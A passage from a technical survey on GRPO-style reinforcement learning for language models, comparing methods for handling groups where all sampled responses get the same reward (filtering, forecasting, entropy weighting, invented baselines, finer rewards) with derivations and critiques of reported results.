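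Other researchers have found much smaller savings. *sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2% reduction in compute relative to *DAPO*. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 27 hours for GRESO, 30 for *DAPO* and 16 for plain GRPO. A likely reason is that GRESO can't skip any prompts during the first epoch, when none has a history, so short runs on large datasets benefit little.

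Skipping also changes what the model trains on, which discarding finished unanimous groups does not. Suppose a prompt has a constant success rate of 0.9, so that 57% of its groups of eight are mixed. If p_e stays at 0.5, GRESO will in the long run generate a group on only 24% of the occasions when the prompt comes up. In general, if u is the chance of a unanimous group, the fraction is

(1 − u/p_e) / (1 − u)

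because the prompt reaches a streak of length z with probability u^z and then waits an average of 1/p_e^z draws for its next visit. The fraction falls to zero when u reaches p_e. At p = 0.01, u is 92%, so the trainer would lose most of the rare successes that dynamic sampling keeps, unless p_e for hard prompts were close to 1.

### Forecasting with a statistical model

GRESO treats a group with one correct answer the same as a group with four, although the first prompt is much more likely to be unanimous next time. A predictor called MoPPS uses the counts. It describes the unknown success rate p by a Beta distribution, and *MaPP* (2026) sets out the update. If the distribution is Beta(a, b) before a visit and k of G responses are correct, it becomes

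Beta(a + k, b + G − k)

with mean (a + k)/(a + b + G). Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely, two correct answers out of eight give Beta(3, 7) and an estimate of 0.3. The trainer then favors prompts with estimates near the middle.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that an estimate of p can mislead if its uncertainty is ignored. If p is known to be 0.5, a group of eight is unanimous 0.8% of the time. If p instead follows Beta(1, 1), which also has a mean of 0.5, the chance is 22%. *ThinkPrior* therefore ranks prompts by the chance of a mixed group, averaged over the uncertainty in p. It also starts from another model's success rates, so it can forecast from the first step. This more than halved the share of unanimous groups early in training. Combined with *DAPO*, it needed 10.6% fewer responses for the same number of updates and the same accuracy on a MATH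 test set.

A Beta distribution that accumulates counts gives old answers as much weight as new ones, even though the model has changed. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) criticizes MoPPS for this and for not using results from one prompt to predict others. The paper instead uses a small predictive model that shares information across prompts. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) lets each estimated success rate drift between visits and treats it as more uncertain after larger updates.

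Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, forecast the outcome of the group directly. Each prompt is in one of three states: all wrong, mixed or all correct. The method estimates how likely the prompt is to move from each state to each other state, and computes

P(mixed next) = Σⱼ P(state j now) × P(from j to mixed)

If a prompt's last group was mixed and the estimated chance of staying mixed is 80%, the forecast chance that its next group will be mixed is 80%. The trainer picks the prompts with the highest forecasts. Old evidence about transitions decays at every step, so the forecasts for prompts that haven't been picked recently drift towards equal chances for all three states. The trainer returns to these prompts when it runs out of prompts with higher forecasts.

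On many tasks, about 90% of the groups chosen this way were mixed. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH averaged 52.1% on five benchmarks, using 737,000 responses and taking 32 hours. Dynamic sampling reached 52.0% with 2.9 million responses in 89 hours, and random selection reached 48.6% in 27 hours. Accuracy and forecasts both got worse when the method gave old evidence the same weight as new, and when it used only the latest result.

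Forecasts based on a prompt's history require repeated visits to that prompt. In *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, Mao and colleagues compared MoPPS with GRPO and dynamic sampling on datasets of different sizes.

| Training problems | GRPO | MoPPS | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, 3,000 | 44.9% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles), 20,000 | 51.6% | 53.5% | 61.5% |
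| DeepScaleR (mathematics), 40,000, 1.5B model | 53.8% | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics), 40,000, 7B model | 61.7% | 61.9% | 63.2% |

MoPPS achieved 70% of dynamic sampling's gain on the smallest dataset and between 13% and 38% on the others. The tasks and models also differ, so dataset size may not be the only cause. The paper's own method replaces unanimous groups with mixed groups from recent steps, without predicting which groups will be unanimous, and corrects for how the model has changed since those steps. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it matched dynamic sampling's 55.1% in 16 hours, the same time as plain GRPO.

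### Stopping a group partway

Zhai and Wang look for evidence within the group, so their method works even the first time a prompt is used. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with eight responses per group and up to 30 actions per response. After ten actions, their gate compares every pair of responses. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one action sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. If the average over all 28 pairs is below 0.12, the gate stops the group and drops it from the loss. For example, if seven responses are identical and the eighth differs in four of its ten actions, the average is 0.10 and the group stops. Responses that begin this similarly are probably either heading for the same success or stuck in the same loop.

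To measure the error rates, Zhai and Wang ran 100 groups to the end, of which 39 were unanimous and 61 mixed. The gate would have stopped 17 of the unanimous groups (44%) and 4 of the mixed ones (7%), so 81% of its stops would have been correct. In each of the 4 mixed groups it would have stopped, the agents had searched the same drawers in the same order. The error rates may be too low because Zhai and Wang chose the threshold on these same groups, although 19 of 20 stops were correct when they ran the tasks again.

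Every group runs for at least ten actions, which limits the saving. Even a perfect gate would save two-thirds of the generation in 39% of groups, or 26% of all generation. The actual gate saves 14% by the same calculation.

In training runs with four random seeds and 60 iterations each, the gate reduced total time by 10.7%. Success on 50 held-out tasks rose from 41.5% to 44.0%, or from 83 to 88 successes in 200 attempts. It rose on three seeds and fell on the fourth, and the average gain is not statistically significant. Zhai and Wang attribute the gain to larger updates, because averaging over fewer zero advantages made the gradient 1.16 times as large. That explanation is doubtful because they used AdamW, which largely cancels a steady change in gradient size.

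### Choosing the group size from a trial run

Sudalairaj and colleagues use a forecast to decide how many responses each prompt gets. Before training, the model answers every problem eight times, which gives an estimate of p. Their rule for the group size starts from the advantage of a correct response when n of the G responses are correct:

A = √((G − n)/n)

This is largest when n = 1. The expected number of correct responses is Gp, and setting it to 1 gives

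G = 1/p

They use groups of 2, 4 or 8 and train on the easiest problems first. They remove problems with an estimated success rate above 75% and mix in only a tenth of the problems that the model never solved.

Many groups are still unanimous when the expected number of correct answers is one. At p = 1/2, half of all groups of two are unanimous. At p = 1/8, 34% of groups of eight are, nearly always because every answer is wrong. A large advantage for one response also doesn't imply a large update for the group. By the group-standard-deviation identity, the update scales with √(G − 1)/G when one answer is correct, which is 0.5 for G = 2 but only 0.33 for G = 8. The rule does save responses on easier problems. At p = 1/2, obtaining a mixed group of two takes four responses on average, compared with about eight for a mixed group of eight.

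Sudalairaj and colleagues compared methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The averages below are calculated from their five benchmark scores. Their published averages for *DAPO*, *Knapsack RL* and *sGPO* are two points higher.

| Method | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 22.3 | 12.9% |
| GRESO | 21.9 | 11.9% |
| *Knapsack RL* | 20.1 | 13.1% |
| *sGPO*, including the trial run | 8.9 | 13.8% |

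Most of the reduction in compute comes from leaving out nearly half of the 14,116 problems. With the same filter and a fixed group size of eight, compute fell to 10.7, but accuracy on AIME 2024 was 27.5%, below *DAPO*'s 29.8%. Adapting the group size raised accuracy to 29.6%, and ordering the problems from easy to hard raised it to 31.0%.

### Stale estimates

A trial run measures the model before training, and its results soon go out of date. After one epoch of *sGPO*, the share of problems the model solved reliably rose from 9.1% to 34.4%, and the share it never solved fell from 37.6% to 29.6%. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same objection to filtering the data in occasional stages, and instead updates its difficulty estimates during training.

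New estimates didn't help in *sGPO*, however. Sudalairaj and colleagues continued from the same checkpoint for a second epoch, once with the original estimates and once with new ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 31% to about 32% with the original estimates but fell to about 25% with the new ones. Resetting the optimiser made no difference. They conclude that the new estimates concentrated training on problems that were too hard.

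With the new estimates, training also dropped problems that the model had just learned. With the old ones, it kept returning to those problems, so if the model lapsed, it could produce a mixed group and be corrected. This explanation would fit the forgetting that Qin and colleagues observed on all-correct prompts, but the experiment doesn't test it. Either way, a more accurate forecast can make training worse if the rule for selecting prompts is poor.

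### Noisy difficulty labels

Estimates from a few responses are unreliable even if the model doesn't change. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* tested a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 1,023 MATH problems and defined a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. It measured agreement between two evaluations as the number of problems that were hard in both, divided by the number that were hard in at least one.

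| Responses per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

These figures come from the paper's fitted distribution of success rates. To test the method, the paper fixed predictions for 40 and 64 responses in advance, and both measurements fell within the predicted ranges.

With eight responses, a success rate of at most 10% means no correct answers, so a "hard" problem is one with an all-wrong group. An agreement of 0.63 implies that about 77% of these problems would get another all-wrong group if the same model tried again. Chance alone could therefore explain much of the change from unanimous to mixed that Zheng and colleagues saw in 20% of prompts, although their model and data were different.

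How a method combines evidence also affects the noise. Pooling 128 responses into one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88. Splitting them into four blocks of 32, and labeling a problem hard only if it was classified as hard in all four, gave 0.79. GRESO's streaks resemble the four-block rule because they classify each group separately and count the results, while a Beta distribution pools the responses. But pooling works best for a fixed model. During training, a longer history reduces noise but includes more responses from older versions of the model.

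A run of failures is an especially poor reason to remove a prompt permanently. The published procedure for finding "unlearnable" prompts excluded 218 prompts because they earned no reward during training. The model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts.

Noisy labels don't necessarily harm training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* compared a selection rule that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal with one that removed 27.6%. With five seeds each, the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in held-out accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

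### Whether starvation explains slow learning

If hard prompts improve slowly only because they rarely produce mixed groups, finding more mixed groups should fix the problem. The table shows the step counts given earlier from *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* alongside its measurements of how fast rewards rose.

| Label | Contributing steps per run | Reward gain per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlearnable" | 2.14 | 0.042 |
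| Learnable | 3.13 | 0.112 |
| Easy | 5.26 | 0.380 |

The "unlearnable" prompts do improve, so the name is misleading. Learnable prompts improved 2.7 times as fast but contributed only 1.5 times as often, so if gains were proportional to the number of contributing steps, frequency would explain only part of the gap. This comparison is rough because updates from other prompts also raise the success rate. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't explain the rest, because on contributing steps it gave "unlearnable" prompts a scaling factor about 17% larger than it gave easy prompts.

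The paper therefore distinguishes exposure starvation, in which a prompt rarely produces a mixed group, from content starvation, in which its correct responses contain little the model can learn from. For example, a response can reach the right answer through poor reasoning. The researchers couldn't test content starvation because they hadn't saved the responses from training. If it is the main reason the model learns slowly from these prompts, better forecasts would save compute on them without speeding up that learning.

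## The case for extracting a signal from unanimous groups

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) argues that unanimous groups, which filters and forecasts both treat as waste, contain usable feedback. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the checker has marked each one wrong, but GRPO loses that information because subtracting the group mean from eight equal rewards leaves every advantage at zero. In the paper's training runs, 30% to 99% of the prompts in each batch had unanimous groups, and generation took about half the time of each step.

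The loss is smaller than it looks. As a baseline, the group mean only scales the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G. Without the division by the standard deviation, the update averaged over many groups for one prompt is therefore

average update = (1 − 1/G) ∇p

where ∇p is the direction that raises the success rate fastest. This average already includes the zeros from unanimous groups. At p = 0.01, most visits contribute nothing, and the rare mixed groups make up for them. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the length of the average update but not its direction.

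Using unanimous groups can therefore help only if it makes the estimate less noisy, shifts weight between prompts or brings in information beyond the checker's verdict. A fixed baseline, token entropy and invented comparison samples all reuse information the trainer already has, while finer rewards add new information about each response.

### A fixed baseline

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group mean with a constant baseline of 0.5 and doubles the result. This gives the Sign advantage, A = 2r − 1, which is +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the rewards in the rest of the group.

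They prove that the push from all-wrong groups is helpful on average. Let q = 1 − p. The average score vector of a wrong response is ∇ log q, which equals −∇p/q. With an advantage of −1, an all-wrong group produces an average update of +∇p/q. Such groups occur with probability q^G, so they contribute

q^G × ∇p/q = q^(G−1) ∇p

The chance that at least one of G responses is correct (pass@G) is 1 − q^G, and its gradient is G q^(G−1) ∇p. All-wrong groups therefore push the model towards a higher pass@G. For a single prompt, the gradient of pass@G points in the same direction as ∇p, so the theorem doesn't give the fixed baseline an objective that GRPO lacks.

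The fixed baseline does change the noise. A baseline reduces noise when it is close to the expected reward, and 0.5 is close only for prompts of medium difficulty. Suppose that the score vectors of right and wrong responses scatter equally. After scaling both updates to the same average length, the variance with the Sign advantage is

(G − 1) / (4G p(1 − p))

times the variance with the group mean. For G = 8, that is 0.9 at p = 0.5, 2.4 at p = 0.1 and 22 at p = 0.01. The fixed baseline is noisiest on the prompts whose groups are usually unanimous.

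The experiments nevertheless show a large gain. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps, using the same number of responses for each method. In one run with groups of four responses, 55% of the 800 recorded groups were all wrong and 15% were all correct. The table gives accuracy on the test set, where the untrained model scored 25.5%.

| Group size | Group mean and standard deviation | Sign advantage |
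|---|---|---|
| 4 (seven seeds each) | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 (seven and five seeds) | 81.7% | 85.8% |

Much of the 45-point gap at G = 4 probably doesn't reflect a difference in mathematical ability. In a separate evaluation on 200 of the test questions, with sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model averaged 81.4%, so it could evidently solve most of the problems it had failed in the main test. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, and the main test looked for the final answer after a particular marker, so many of the failures may have been due to length or format. In the separate evaluation, the Sign model scored 93.2% and the group-mean model 85.3%, a gap of about eight points.

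The jump from 28.4% to 81.7% for the group mean is also too large for unanimous groups to explain easily. On Big-Math, going from four responses to eight reduced the share of unanimous groups only from 59% to 44%. The runs with eight responses also accumulated gradients over more samples and cut answers off at 192 tokens.

On the harder MATH-500 test, the Sign advantage did better in a single run with G = 4 (36.8% against 31.8%) but worse over three seeds with G = 8 (29.3% against 32.3%). A weaker model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 17.4% both before and after training. Nie and colleagues explain that a model can't learn much from all-wrong groups when p is close to zero, because ∇p is then also close to zero. They didn't compare their method with dynamic sampling.

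The Sign advantage also affects mixed groups. With one correct answer out of four, the advantages sum to −2 instead of zero, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from unanimous groups.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

Le and colleagues leave mixed groups alone. Their method, RL-ZVP, uses GRPO's advantages there and gives each token of a unanimous group its own advantage, based on how uncertain the model was at that point. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token distribution, with the sum running over the vocabulary:

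H_t = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

It is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The advantages are

all correct: A_t = α H_t

all wrong: A_t = −α (H_max − H_t)

where H_max is the highest entropy in the response and α is a scaling factor, set to 0.1. Training treats the entropies as fixed numbers, so it doesn't try to change them directly.

High-entropy tokens often mark where reasoning can branch. In a correct response, RL-ZVP reinforces these tokens most and leaves routine text almost unchanged. In a wrong response, it penalises them least, so the model can still take the same branch and continue it differently.

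### One all-wrong group of eight

Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, and the most uncertain token in one of them has an entropy of 2. The table shows the advantages of three tokens in that response.

| Token | Entropy | GRPO | Fixed baseline | RL-ZVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near certain (probability 0.99) | 0.06 | 0 | −1 | −0.19 |
| Even choice between two tokens | 0.69 | 0 | −1 | −0.13 |
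| Most uncertain | 2.00 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

GRPO leaves the model unchanged. The fixed baseline pushes down every token of all eight responses equally. RL-ZVP penalises the near-certain token most but barely changes its logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). This is because the penalty is multiplied by the derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit, which is 1 minus the probability. The push on the logit is −0.19 × 0.01, or about −0.002, for the near-certain token and −0.13 × 0.5, or −0.065, for the even choice. In practice, RL-ZVP acts most strongly on tokens of intermediate uncertainty.

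Lowering the probability of wrong answers raises that of other answers, but not necessarily of the right one. Take a simplified model that picks one of three answers, each with its own logit: A (wrong) with probability 0.70, B (wrong) with 0.29 and C (right) with 0.01. Suppose a group contains six As and two Bs. With a fixed baseline, the push on each logit is the answer's probability minus its share of the group:

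- A: 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05
- B: 0.29 − 0.25 = +0.04
- C: 0.01 − 0 = +0.01

The right answer gains, but B gains four times as much because it happened to come up slightly less often than expected. If one of the eight answers had been C, GRPO would have raised C by 0.33.

Over 100 visits to this prompt, about 92 groups would be all wrong. With the fixed baseline, they would raise C by 0.92 in total. The seven or eight mixed groups would raise it by about 2.6 under ordinary GRPO. So all-wrong groups do contain a signal, but the signal from each group is weak, and chance differences between the wrong answers add noise.

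All-wrong groups should be more useful when the wrong answers share a fault, such as being too long or leaving out the answer marker. The updates from different problems then all lower the probability of that fault, and the model has many possible answers without it. This would fit the large gain on GSM8K and the lack of a reliable gain on MATH-500, though Nie and colleagues didn't sort the wrong answers by cause.

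### RL-ZVP against GRPO and filtering

Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the *DAPO* problems. The averages in the table are calculated from their scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Responses generated | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 541,000 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| RL-ZVP | 541,000 | 1,056 | 55.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited responses | 827,000 | 32 | 35.1% |
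| Dynamic sampling, equal updates | 2,859,000 | 1,056 | 49.6% |
| GRESO, equal updates | 2,159,000 | 1,056 | 49.0% |

The comparison with GRPO is fair because both methods generated the same number of responses and made the same number of updates. RL-ZVP also scored higher than dynamic sampling while generating less than a fifth as many responses.

The third row is weak evidence about dynamic sampling because the model was hardly trained. It could solve only about 2% of the problems at the start, so the trainer had to sample about 50 groups for each one it kept and used up its budget after filling two batches. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on MATH, dynamic sampling made 320 updates on the same number of responses as GRPO and averaged 30.6%, compared with 31.1% for GRPO and 33.9% for RL-ZVP. When dynamic sampling made as many updates as the others, it reached 32.9% but used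 2.45 times as many responses.

For most benchmarks, Le and colleagues report the best of many checkpoints, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate more. That doesn't explain the largest gain, on OlympiadBench (58.2% against 49.6% for GRPO), because there they evaluated only the final 8-billion-parameter model. Training on another dataset, NuminaMath, gave average gains over GRPO of 1.6 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger.

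They also removed parts of the method, using the smaller model and three benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP, α = 0.1 | 49.9% |
| All-correct groups only | 47.8% |
| All-wrong groups only | 47.3% |
| +1 and −1 instead of entropy weights | 46.9% |
| α = 0.05 | 46.8% |
| α = 0.2 | 48.2% |
| α = 0.3 | 45.8% |

The version with +1 and −1 applies the Sign advantage to unanimous groups and uses GRPO for mixed groups. It gained almost nothing, which is evidence against the simplest form of the argument. Le and colleagues conclude that the checker's verdict isn't enough without the right weights on the updates. But removing the entropy weights also made the advantages much larger. A version with a smaller constant, such as ±0.1, would show whether entropy matters or only the size of the advantages.

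The gain disappears when α is halved or tripled. Much of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, on which the full method got 156 of 320 answers right and GRPO got 135. With a test that small, the ranking of the partial versions is uncertain.

### Invented comparison samples

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, restore the variation in a unanimous group by adding rewards that no response earned. Their method, AVSPO, starts by measuring the advantage collapse rate (ACR). For a batch of N groups, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the rewards in group j,

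ACR = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[σⱼ < τ]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is 10⁻⁶, so with right-or-wrong rewards, ACR is the share of unanimous groups. Under GRPO with groups of eight, ACR averaged between 28% and 45% for six Qwen2.5 models and was lowest for the largest model.

These figures are higher than the choice of problems would suggest. He and colleagues chose 500 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30% to 50% of the time. At those success rates, at most 5.8% of groups of eight should be unanimous, but the same model's ACR averaged 40%. Either the difficulty estimates were rough or the success rates during training were very different.

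A higher ACR in the first 100 steps correlated strongly with lower final accuracy on MATH-500 across 245 training setups (r = −0.785). The setups varied in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so the correlation may only reflect differences in how well each model could solve its problems. When He and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, ACR fell steadily from 46% to 8%, but accuracy peaked at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5.

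If ACR exceeds an adjustable threshold, AVSPO treats each unanimous group as follows:

1. It sets the number of invented rewards, K, to G × √ACR, rounded up.
2. For an all-correct group, it spaces the invented rewards evenly between 0 and 1. For an all-wrong group, it spaces them evenly from 0.1/K up to 0.1.
3. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the real and invented rewards together.
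4. It uses these to calculate the advantages of the G real responses. The invented rewards have no text attached, so they produce no gradient of their own.

For an all-wrong group of eight with an ACR of 75%, K is 7. The combined mean is 0.0267 and the standard deviation is 0.0345, which gives every real response an advantage of −0.77. An all-correct group would get +0.77. The value 0.1 does not affect these advantages, because multiplying the invented rewards by a constant scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

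AVSPO therefore amounts to a fixed baseline. The real responses in a unanimous group all have the same reward, so they get the same advantage however the invented rewards are spaced. The invented rewards only determine the size of that advantage, which for G = 8 ranges from 0.35 when K = 1 to 0.81 when K = 8. Unlike the Sign advantage, AVSPO leaves mixed groups unchanged.

The results are much better than those for constant advantages in the RL-ZVP ablation. He et al. compared four methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three seeds each.

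| Method | Responses, relative to GRPO | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 65.0% |
| Unanimous groups dropped | 1.0 | 67.1% |
| Dynamic sampling | 1.8 | 68.3% |
| AVSPO | 1.0 | 74.1% |

Across all six models, AVSPO averaged about four to six points more than GRPO with the same number of responses. It raised accuracy on a set of Python programming problems from 83.7% to 86.7%. In an ablation on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds, GRPO scored 58.6% on MATH-500. Applying AVSPO only to all-correct groups raised the score to 60.8%, applying it only to all-wrong groups raised it to 63.2%, and applying it to both raised it to 67.2%.

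Judging by some of the other numbers, the GRPO baseline seems to have been weak. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 80.2% on GSM8K before training, 49.8% after GRPO and 59.3% after AVSPO. Five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K after AVSPO than before training. He and colleagues gave the untrained models the better of two prompts, which may account for part of the drop. Even so, some of AVSPO's advantage over GRPO comes from reducing accuracy less.

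The adaptive threshold may have had no effect. He and colleagues describe 500 steps as one pass through 500 problems, which implies one group per step. ACR would then always be 0 or 1, every unanimous group would exceed the threshold, and K would always be 8. Fixed thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would be equivalent to the adaptive one, so the differences between their scores (64.8%, 65.4% and 63.9%) and the adaptive threshold's 67.2% would have to be due to chance. However, the paper elsewhere gives one problem per GPU, or eight per step, in which case the threshold could matter.

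AVSPO reduced ACR by 58% to 63%, but this probably isn't a sign of learning. When AVSPO treated only all-correct groups, their share fell from 15.2% to 4.2%. Making correct answers more likely should make all-correct groups more common, so the count after treatment probably includes the invented rewards. If so, the reduction mostly reflects how often AVSPO intervened.

Invented rewards bias the update relative to GRPO's. He and colleagues prove that the difference is at most

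B × √(K/G) × ACR

where B is the greatest possible length of a score vector. They conclude that AVSPO converges to the same solutions as GRPO if ACR falls to zero. In the training runs described earlier, though, all-correct groups became more common as the model improved, so ACR may well rise. The bias is less harmful than the word suggests, because the average update for each prompt still points along ∇p, just as with a fixed baseline. What changes is the weighting, which shifts towards prompts the model nearly always or almost never solves.

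### Reinforcing mastered prompts

On an all-correct group, all three methods raise the probability of correct answers the model already gives. Near p = 1, the success rate can barely rise, and the main effect may be to make the answers more alike. Suppose the model has two correct solutions to a problem and uses each half the time. If one of them appears in five of eight responses, a fixed baseline raises its logit by 0.125 and lowers the other's by the same amount, whereas GRPO makes no update. After the fixed-baseline update, the model favors one solution, and no difference in reward pushes it back toward an even split.

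He et al. respond that AVSPO's advantages never exceed 1 in a unanimous group and that clipping stops a token's gradient once its probability has risen far enough. Both limits apply within a single round of training. The probability ratio resets to 1 when the model generates new responses, so small updates in the same direction can still add up across rounds.

The experiments haven't shown a serious loss of diversity. Le and colleagues report that entropy fell under RL-ZVP, but with the 8-billion-parameter model it levelled off after about 300 updates. The chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts was 4.0 points higher than with GRPO, a somewhat smaller gain than the 5.2 points in average accuracy. In the sampled GSM8K test by Nie and colleagues, the Sign model solved 99.4% of problems at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 99.0% for the group-mean model and 97.2%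 for the untrained one. That test could hardly have detected a loss with scores so close to 100%, and it used only one checkpoint per method.

Reinforcing correct responses to mastered prompts might also protect against forgetting. Liao and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting with a KL penalty on all-correct groups. None of these studies measured whether the model could still solve the problems it had mastered.

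### Finer rewards

A unanimous group stops being unanimous if the reward distinguishes between its responses. The trainer can then compare them with one another as usual, instead of pushing them all in the same direction. *Prism-GRPO*, which trains robot-control models, does this by adding a quality score q between 0 and 1:

reward = success + λq, with λ = 0.2

Since λ is below 1, every success scores higher than every failure. The combined rewards in a group can therefore all be equal only if the outcomes are, so the chance of a complete tie, δ, is at most p^G + (1 − p)^G, the chance with right-or-wrong rewards. *Prism-GRPO* uses this to prove that the combined rewards never increase the expected number of responses needed to find a group with a reward gradient, which is G/(1 − δ). If q is continuous, exact ties have probability zero and every group is usable.

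The theorem guarantees differences in reward but doesn't show that learning from them improves success. For that, *Prism-GRPO* assumes that the gradients of success and quality, g_s and g_q, don't conflict, meaning that their dot product isn't negative. The combined update then satisfies

g_s · (g_s + λg_q) = |g_s|² + λ g_s · g_q ≥ |g_s|²

so a small enough step can't reduce the success rate. Checking the assumption directly would take gradients of the full model over many batches, so the paper relies on its results instead. In simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, quality was based on the strongest force on any object other than the target. The method reached given success rates with up to 56% fewer attempts than training on success alone.

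*Prism-GRPO* also explains why a trainer shouldn't divide by the group's standard deviation here. Suppose all eight attempts fail, four with a quality of 0.5 and four with 0.6, and their rewards are 0.10 and 0.12. GRPO would turn this difference into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half the attempts had succeeded. *Prism-GRPO* subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts from each reward and doesn't rescale, which gives advantages of about ±0.011.

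For language models, *SCOPE-RL* uses different rewards before and after the model can solve a problem. Its first stage is the partial-credit scheme described earlier. With m sub-questions, the reward is

0.5 × (number correct before the first mistake)/m + 0.5 × (1 if everything is correct, otherwise 0)

The second stage returns to the original problems. Wrong answers earn zero, and a separate language model labels each step of a correct answer as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. Correct answers earn more if they have a higher share of useful steps and fewer steps overall, so an all-correct group usually has differences in reward to learn from.

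| Qwen3-8B-Instruct trained on | GRPO | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* problems | 55.8% | 65.9% | 66.4% |
| Big-Math | 53.6% | 62.4% | 64.8% |

Most of the improvement in average accuracy comes from the stage that helps with hard problems. Grading correct answers more finely added 0.5 and 2.4 points, and the final models used 16% and 27% fewer tokens than those trained with GRPO. Liu and colleagues gave GRPO the same total optimiser budget as both stages combined, but the comparison is not fully equal because the first stage generates a second group for each hard problem, and the method also relies on prepared sub-questions with known answers and a second model to grade steps. The second stage keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it can turn small differences in the grader's scores into full-sized advantages in an all-correct group.

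Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, avoid the need for a grader by using the model's own probabilities. They measure how much the reasoning T raises the log-probability of the answer A to question Q, per token of the answer:

(1/|A|) [log π(A given Q and T) − log π(A given Q)]

They add this score to the reward for correct responses and subtract it from the reward for wrong ones, along with a second score based on the model's confidence at key tokens. The first score varied within the group in more than 95% of zero-advantage batches and was generally higher in all-correct groups than in all-wrong ones.

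Variation within a unanimous group is weak evidence that a signal is useful for training, since random numbers would also vary. The difference in the signal between all-correct and all-wrong groups doesn't show that it is useful either, because training compares responses within a group. A correct answer that depends more on its written reasoning isn't necessarily better than another correct answer.

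With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. Chen and colleagues took the baseline results from other papers, so the training budgets may differ. Replacing the method's scores with random numbers of the same size, while keeping everything else fixed, would show how much of the gain comes from what the scores measure.

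## Which responses in mixed groups should count most

Masking, refilling and forecasting are all meant to produce batches with few or no unanimous groups. Researchers disagree about how to use the mixed groups that remain. Some want to give more weight to hard prompts, and others to prompts of medium difficulty. Some train on only part of each group, or only on its correct responses.

### How GRPO and Dr. GRPO weight difficulty

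By the group-standard-deviation identity, GRPO's update for a mixed group is σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋) and Dr. GRPO's is σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋). In a very large group, σ is √(p(1 − p)). The average score vector of a correct response is ∇ log p, or ∇p/p, and that of a wrong one is ∇ log(1 − p), or −∇p/(1 − p). Therefore

s̄₊ − s̄₋ = ∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

Multiplying by σ² leaves ∇p, so Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate itself. Multiplying by σ gives

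GRPO update = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

so GRPO maximises an arcsine function of the success rate, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The arcsine curve is steepest near 0 and 1. A small gain in success rate at p = 0.05 counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5. Dr. GRPO's developers considered this a bias towards very easy and very hard prompts, and removed the division by σ to get rid of it.

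Bay and Yearick also give the two weights as √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and p(1 − p) for Dr. GRPO. These formulas measure the size of the update when each prompt has a single parameter θ and p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). They seem to imply the opposite because both peak at p = 0.5, but this is because ∇p is p(1 − p) in that model, so the success rate changes little with θ near 0 and 1. GRPO partly compensates for this small gradient, while Dr. GRPO does not.

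Using these formulas, they calculated how each method would divide its gradient among the Big-Math problems if groups were very large.

| Success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

At G = 8, the difference between the two methods nearly disappears. In their simulation, extreme prompts received 14.3% of the gradient under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO, because in most groups from such prompts every response gets the same reward, and those groups contribute nothing under either method.

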